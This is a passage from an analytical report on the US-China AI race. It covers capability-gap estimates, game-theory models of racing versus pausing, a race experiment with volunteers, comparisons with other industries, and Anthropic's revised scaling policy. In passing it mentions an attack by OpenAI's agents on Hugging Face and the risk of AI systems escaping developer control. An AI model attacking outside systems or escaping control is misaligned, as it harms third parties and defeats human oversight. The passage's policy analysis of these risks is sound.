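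It is less clear that China is trying to win the same race. Its AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but does not make clear what the percentages measure. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, presents the plan as evidence that Beijing judges success by how widely AI is used rather than by who has the best model. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China was "running several different AI races" at once. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* faults a US government commission for calling for a race to AGI without real evidence that China was running one.

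China's emphasis on adoption may partly reflect its shortage of advanced chips, and its developers keep building more capable general models. But adoption could bring political influence regardless of who has the best model. Chinese companies give away most of their best models, which has made those models popular abroad, including in the United States. Freeing American developers from safety rules would do little to reduce that popularity.

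### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. Since 2023, every model with the top score at its release has been American. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of 7 months later, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open models, whose weights the developer publishes, with closed ones. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated on 29 May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the estimate does not measure the gap between China and the United States, because a Chinese company can keep its best model closed and American companies publish open models too.

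In the same estimate, the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI puts the gap at four months and at 8 points on its index. It also reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points would be about seven months of progress. The delay can be measured by counting back to the first closed model that matched the open model's score, or by how far the best closed model has moved ahead since then. The results can differ widely because companies release models in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a snapshot of another index from 17 June 2026 and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

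Public tests probably make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Release dates can also mislead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's average for this reason.

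| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models since 2023, by public release | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Closed and open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model to match it | 3.4 months |
| ChinaTalk | American and Chinese models, allowing for unreleased ones | About 9 months |

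Some estimates of the lead are lower. For example, a Cipher Brief article that stresses China's strength in putting AI to use gives a figure of two to three months.

A general index averages over many skills, so the gap in a dangerous skill can be smaller than the index shows. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software with little supervision. Attacking computer systems takes largely the same skill, so the US lead may be shortest in cyberattacks, where a few months matter most.

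None of these figures establishes how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down how large it should be, and none had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Without a stated threshold, fear of China can justify setting aside any law for as long as the rivalry lasts.

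### Testing Abiri's three assumptions

According to Abiri, the case for deregulating to win the AI race assumes that a lead will last, that regulation greatly slows development, and that deregulation improves security on balance. He rejects all three assumptions, but the evidence against some is stronger than the evidence against others.

Abiri disputes the assumption that a lead lasts, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He is right that individual capabilities spread quickly, but American developers have stayed ahead since 2023 by releasing new models as Chinese developers matched the old ones. A lead of several months can also appear as a small percentage gap if the test no longer separates strong models well.

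The American lead seems to depend more on chips than on light regulation. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that gap by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

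If Chinese developers rely on copying American models, an American slowdown would also slow China, because they would have fewer new models to copy. A ChinaTalk writer reckons that if copying saves them six months and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the balance might change very little. The estimate of how much time copying saves is based on little evidence, however, and American companies are trying to stop the practice. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If those measures keep working, the American lead should grow, but China would depend less on American progress, so a slowdown would shrink that lead faster.

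Abiri claims that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental law, and one review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness, which is a weaker result than he needs. He also writes that investment flows towards regulated markets. But every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, which has no general AI statute, rather than the European Union, which has the AI Act. Capital and chips may explain most of that difference. China remains the closest competitor to the United States, though it has regulated AI for years and censors its chatbots.

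The evidence is better for the modest claim that most proposed safety rules would cost little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of concrete proposals at perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough conversion into time. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power and a ratio of 16 (four doublings) gives a lead of 13 months, then

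lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂ *R*.

A rule that took 2 per cent of American computing power would then shorten the lead by about three days, and one that took half would shorten it by a little over three months. The formula assumes computing power alone determines the lead. It also leaves out rules that delay releases directly, such as a compulsory test that adds six weeks to each one.

Abiri's case is strongest on security, where he points to dangers that do not depend on which country leads. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA and risk tests for new models can protect Americans from terrorists and accidents, and a lead over China cannot replace them. But a lead gives American defenders the best tools first. A rule that held back only American models for long enough could give China that advantage, so it might not make the country safer.

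All this limits what the argument for speed can justify, even if Sacks is right that every month counts. Colorado's original AI Act, for example, did not cap developers' computing power or require a waiting period before release, so suspending it would have done almost nothing to keep the United States ahead of China.

### The missile gap

Americans have overestimated a rival in a technological race before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Based on its estimate of what Soviet factories could produce, the US Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 500 such missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears by boasting about Soviet missile production. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential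 campaign.

American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new Secretary of Defense, told reporters that he had found no missile gap in the Soviets' favour. A National Intelligence Estimate that September put the Soviets at only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, and historians now think about four were in service. The United States had dozens, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

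*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The comparison is good where they infer capability from resources, as the Air Force did with Soviet missiles. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian notes that it lacks the chips to use that power for computation. Others point to China's large supply of engineers, to which Qian replies that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

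The missile gap is a weaker guide to how far behind China is. Intelligence agencies could not count Soviet missiles in 1957, whereas anyone can test a Chinese model once it is public. The Air Force's forecast was at least 20 times too high, while Chinese models are in fact only months behind. The main dispute now is how fast China would advance if the United States slowed down, which cannot be observed directly the way satellites could photograph missiles. The missile gap is a good reason to demand evidence for alarming forecasts, but it does not show that the forecast about China is false.

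### How talk of a race affects cooperation

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous even if no race exists yet. A government that hears a rival talk of winning has a reason to speed up, which confirms the rival's fears. Such talk also makes it harder to discuss risks openly or work together on safety. Capelouto reports a small example from 2026, when allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scholars.

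Some of those who promote the idea of a race also profit from it. Transformer traces how American companies spread the idea from 2017 onwards and notes the defence contracts that followed, including one worth $249 million for the data company Scale in 2022. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", yet he wants to sell it more chips, arguing that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Such commercial interests are a reason to check these claims against the measured gap between the two countries, though they do not make the claims untrue.

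The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay partly fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* reports that the state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a veiled appeal to contain China, and that a foreign ministry spokesman said fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt AI governance. According to Mint's *AI race*, Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that worry Americans. But his reason was that China was behind, not that Americans had talked of a race. Beijing may also be reacting to American chip controls, so the effect of rhetoric alone is hard to isolate.

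Both governments recognise some of the same dangers. China's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, and Xi said in July 2026 that it should always remain under human control. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

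Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* criticizes the meeting for producing little of substance on AI and dealing mainly with trade and resources. This is fair if the aim was to slow the race, since the two governments announced no joint limit on development. But a channel for communicating about incidents could be useful if an AI system escaped its developer's control, and neither side would have to give up its lead to use it. A limit on development would require much more trust, because each government would need a way to check what the other's companies were training.

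## How competition affects safety in models, experiments and other industries

A developer that expects its rivals to skimp on precautions has a reason to skimp too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and researchers still build on their model.

### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

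A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how strongly it minds losing. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners, so when μ is large, skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

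Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing, so it expects to gain ε*se*/μ. But the cut also raises the chance of a disaster by ε if the team wins. The team wins with probability 1/*n*, so it expects to lose ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*).

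How much safety teams choose depends on what they know about capabilities. In the table, a safety level above 1 means full precautions. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk is zero once μ reaches *en*. When teams know only their own, the formula shown holds until μ reaches *en* − *e* + 1, after which the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*), which shrinks as μ grows but never reaches zero. When all capabilities are public, the last term of the formula is omitted if μ is below *e*. The last two columns give the average risk for two teams when μ is 1.5.

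| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability, with a gap Δ between the top two | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*) | 52% | 30% |

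For example, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) might have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If they know nothing about capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the stronger team wins with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker one 0.45, and the winner's risk rises to 40 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team cuts its safety to 0.3, because the weaker team could then tie only by taking no precautions. The stronger team still wins, but with a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

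Knowing a rival's position is dangerous in a close contest because the leader can see how little room it has for precautions. Without that knowledge, it would set its precautions for an average contest. But a leader that knows it is far enough ahead takes full precautions, which is why public information is slightly safer than private information when *e* is 0.5. This supports the case for a large American lead, but it doesn't show how large the lead should be, since nobody can measure capability in the model's units.

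The example also shows that the effect of a safety rule depends on which teams it binds. If a law made both teams take full precautions, both would slow down equally, the stronger team would still win, and there would be no disaster. If the law bound only the stronger team, its score would fall to 0.2, and the weaker team could win with any safety level below 0.7. The risk of disaster would be just over 30 per cent, less than half the risk in the open race, but the stronger team would have lost. So advocates of speed are right that a one-sided rule can let a rival win. This is much less likely if precautions slow development only slightly, as the estimate of 1 to 2 per cent for concrete safety proposals suggests.

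Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With five teams that are bitter rivals and know nothing about capabilities, the risk rises from 25 to 70 per cent. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

All these results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single winner, only the winner's precautions matter, and nobody can make a binding agreement or enforce a law. The models also assume that no team considers a disaster worse than losing. A bitter rival gets a payoff of 0 either way, so it has nothing to lose by taking risks when it is behind.

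### When mutual restraint is stable

If the two bitter rivals who know nothing about capabilities both took full precautions, each could expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of the 0.375 it gets from racing. Neither can rely on the other to do this, because each would gain by cutting its precautions a little. The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, disputes that this describes AI. It traces the idea to the common argument that "if we don't build it, then they will".

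*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at almost everything) is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. The first column of figures below uses the paper's illustrative payoffs. The second changes one number to turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

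| What happens | Payoff to a state in a trust dilemma | Payoff to a state in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 2 | 12 |
| Both states race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, because racing is then worth 12 and holding back is worth 10. In the trust dilemma, holding back is stable once both states expect it. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good whenever *p* is 1/9 or more, so a state needs only modest confidence that its rival will hold back.

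The result therefore depends on the reasons for valuing racing alone at 2 rather than 12. Katzke and Futerman start from the race advocates' own belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved very fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. The few people who controlled it would also have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A democracy that won the race might not remain one, particularly because it would have built the system quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

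These dangers do not make restraint the best choice for every state. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that would race. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own project and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the government does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Leaders who expect to control the system may also welcome the power it would give them at home, in which case the third danger would not deter them.

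States would also need some way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a project on that scale would need huge data centres that other governments could see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less optimistic about measuring AI power, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Developers also train commercial models in large data centres, so seeing one does not show what it is being used for. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computation.

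Better inspection could help even if information can be dangerous, because the kind of information matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and so how much safety they must give up to win. An inspector would tell a state whether its rival was keeping to an agreement, and a state that knows its rival is complying has a reason to comply too.

### How bad a disaster has to be

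In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate when a state would pause out of self-interest. Their model has two states, each of which either pauses or races. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so its safety level *s* is 0.85. A state that pauses and still wins has no risk of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses *C*.

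The model also needs a measure of how uncertain the technology is, σ. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins. Let *q* be the probability that a state would lose if both made the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which measures the speed that a state gains by racing. The state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *Wq*(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1,

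and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sWq*(exp(*B*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If two states are equally capable, so that *q* is 0.5, and *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

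A gap between the states makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 in the model's units, it will pause even against a racing follower once *C* reaches about 1.4, but the follower will not join until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it. People who oppose an American pause fear this outcome, and in the model it can happen between rational states.

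This model differs most from Armstrong and colleagues' in how bad a disaster can be. In their model a disaster is worth 0, equivalent to setting *C* to 0, far below the 1.6 that equal rivals would need for a stable pause. Leaders who think losing control of AI would be much worse than losing to China should want a pause if they can trust China to pause too, while those who consider the two equally bad should race.

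The threshold for a mutual pause also depends on the winner's advantage, and falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if *W* falls from 1 to 0.7. Evidence that a lead lasts only months, or that armies take years to use it, therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. A lower risk from racing makes restraint harder to sustain. If the risk were 5 per cent instead of 15, the threshold would rise to about 2.9.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause may be closer than people assume because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and President Biden's executive order of the same year. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which suggests that official concern can also fall. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.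 These are reasons to check the paper's choice of numbers, though they don't affect its algebra.

Other game theorists have found that the result depends on which risks and returns they include. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) finds that including growing risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel and colleagues report that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also for RAND, includes the returns that a country earns from AI on the way to AGI. A country that pauses gives up some of those returns, so counting them makes pausing less attractive.

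All these models of states leave out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues note that a president facing an election may choose what helps in the short term even if it harms the country later. The models also leave out the main difference between a race among countries and a race among companies. Congress can bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, but no higher authority can punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement.

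### A race between paid participants

None of these models shows how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with online volunteers. Its main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose a safe move, which advanced them by 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally. Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. If both players made the same move, each earned 1 unit for safe play or 2 for unsafe play. If their moves differed, the unsafe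 player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6.

At the end of the race, a winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and the actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. With a maximum of 90 per cent, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 60 per cent chance of losing the money.

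Under these rules, a player can gain from a little recklessness, even at the highest risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Two players who always play safe earn 59 units each. If both always play unsafe, each can expect only 6.8. But a player who makes one unsafe move against a player who makes none wins by half a step and can expect about 99 units, while the other gets 8.6. Each player therefore has an incentive to make one unsafe move, although both would be better off if neither did.

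Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected people who took more risk in a choice between gambles to play unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Participants played unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. After seeing early results, the researchers added the 10 per cent group, who played unsafe 64 per cent of the time. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages but not in the main regression.

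The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of their regression, the coefficient for an opponent's unsafe move in the previous round was 0.607. This is a change in the log odds, so the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.83 times (exp(0.607)) as high as after a safe move by the opponent. A player who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe would have a chance of about 65 per cent. This ratio applies to a player whose own last move was safe and whose position in the race was average.

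The size of the pattern depends on the statistical method. The type of model the researchers preregistered, which allows for differences between pairs, gave a coefficient of 0.282 (an odds ratio of about 1.33). This narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Some pairs may have contained two people inclined to play unsafe, which would make each seem to copy the other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the results are associations and do not show that one player's move caused the next.

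The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still. In the fullest regression, when both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of unsafe play by a factor of about 1.34 (*p* = 0.048). When the researchers left out players' first-round moves, the effect was no longer significant. In the simplest regression, being further behind went with slightly lower odds of unsafe play. The experiment more clearly suggests that people respond to a rival's recklessness.

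The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people take more risks, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize. A setback also cost the winner only a few pounds and harmed nobody else, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the race. That might make a real developer more careful than the participants, or less careful if others would bear most of the harm. Real developers also have employees who may object, customers who may leave and governments that may punish them.

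### What experts expect

Specialists expect competition to do serious harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and each specialist rated only those in areas they knew about.

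The experts gave competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. This tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights and institutions.

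With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7 per cent, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts expected precautions to help less with AI concentrating power in a few hands, lowering that estimate only from 18 to 11 per cent. A policy that gives a president or a few companies more control to manage a race could reduce the first risk but increase the second.

These figures are opinions and are probably high, because the participants were specialists in AI risk, many of whom had put themselves forward. Studies of forecasting have found that such specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues also left "pragmatic" precautions undefined, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. The survey is better evidence that specialists think the danger from competition can be reduced than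 of how large that danger is.

### Garages, laboratories and nuclear plants

Other industries offer evidence about real businesses and scientists with more at stake. Their record is mixed.

New York State requires drivers to have their vehicles' emissions tested at private garages. The state limits what garages can charge, so they cannot compete much on price, but they can attract drivers who want to pass by being lenient, which is illegal. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Competitors were not assigned to garages at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods may account for part of the result, but the lost customers make competition a convincing explanation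 for the leniency.

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, compete to publish first. They deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how important its structure would be. The most promising structures attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

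Work on promising proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at research consortia whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker there, which suggests that the race caused at least part of it. In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, they found that teams that lost a race received about 20 per cent fewer citations and ended up with about 45 per cent of the two teams' combined total. So a race can lead scientists to rush and do worse work even when second place still earns a good share of the credit.

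From the late 1990s, after many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the 103 American nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices, but the new owners earned more by producing more, and critics feared that they would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, using records of unplanned shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious regulatory violations and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the sold reactors ran more efficiently.

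Hausman's result has limits. None of the reactors melted down, so her data provide little evidence about the rarest and worst accidents. The new owners also weren't racing to be first at anything. Deregulation applied to electricity prices, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, kept all its powers.

| Industry | What cutting corners can gain | Who can see that something went wrong | Who checks |
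|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions testing | Customers who want to pass | Hardly anyone | The garage, under state oversight |
| Structural biology | Credit for publishing first | Other scientists, once the data are public | Journals and the database |
| Nuclear power | Lower costs and less time shut down | The owner, the regulator and often the public | Federal inspectors based at each plant |

The comparison suggests that competition's effect on safety depends on who notices a failure and who bears the consequences. A lenient garage keeps a customer, while the extra pollution is spread across many people who will never know where it came from. An unexpected reactor shutdown immediately costs the owner revenue, so careful maintenance serves both safety and profit. The owner must also carry liability insurance and answer to on-site inspectors and a regulator that can order the plant to close. Structural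 biology falls in between, because the database makes poor work visible, but usually only after the researchers have received credit for it. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most.

Frontier AI shares features with all three. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has shortened its safety tests, just as they cannot tell whether a garage has been lenient. Companies have already revised their safety policies with competitors in mind. As in structural biology, being first brings attention, but the follower still gets a share. Some failures, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, are as visible as a reactor shutdown. But a developer may profit from a model long before a hidden flaw does harm, and the harm may fall on people who never used the model.

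The United States has no federal inspector for AI with powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its review of frontier models before release is voluntary. The evidence from other industries therefore does little to support the argument for speed, since removing safety rules would make AI more like the garages. It supports the argument for early standards only if someone can enforce them. Congress provided that enforcement for nuclear power in 1974, when it created the commission by statute and gave it authority to inspect plants and shut them down, an authority that neither the industry's promises nor a president's request could have given it.

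## Whether AI companies' own rules hold under competition

A company can write a rule much faster than a legislature can pass one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for training and releasing its own models, in September 2023. Two years later, California enacted SB 53, the first American statute to require frontier developers to publish such policies. Companies can therefore act in time, but whether they act well enough depends on what they do when a safety rule makes them fall behind a rival.

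### How one company's rules spread

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top". If one developer showed that strong precautions were practical, others might adopt them, and lawmakers would have a working example to build on.

There is some evidence that other companies adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. According to the UK government, 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised in May 2024 not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

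Anthropic was not the only influence on the safety policies that other AI companies later published. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic traces the idea to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and to proposals from governments. President Biden had also obtained safety promises from leading developers in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy first appeared. Companies that published policies later may have been responding to governments as much as imitating a competitor. A clearer case of one company following another came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly pledged to match him, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

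Publishing a policy is easy, so it matters more whether a company will spend the money and staff needed to follow one. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, as well as security meant to stop most non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic expected the security to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. It put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, before any American statute required such a policy, and some other companies have built similar filters. This is the best evidence that a leading company can follow an expensive rule in a competitive market.

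### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's harder promise covered what it would do if its safeguards were not ready in time. It described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In the May 2025 version, it promised to "pause training" if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready. In an extreme case, it would withdraw a released model or delete its weights.

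Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund show that it had already widened the exception for careless rivals.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What it could do if a rival was careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | Loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
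| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | The same | Lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To keep its existing safeguards, while recommending stronger ones for the whole industry | Go ahead, unless it has a significant lead |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a collective action problem for the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise before any rival had forced the choice, because it expected competition to make the promise too damaging to keep.

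Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. One was that its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A single company may also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act by this stage, but federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

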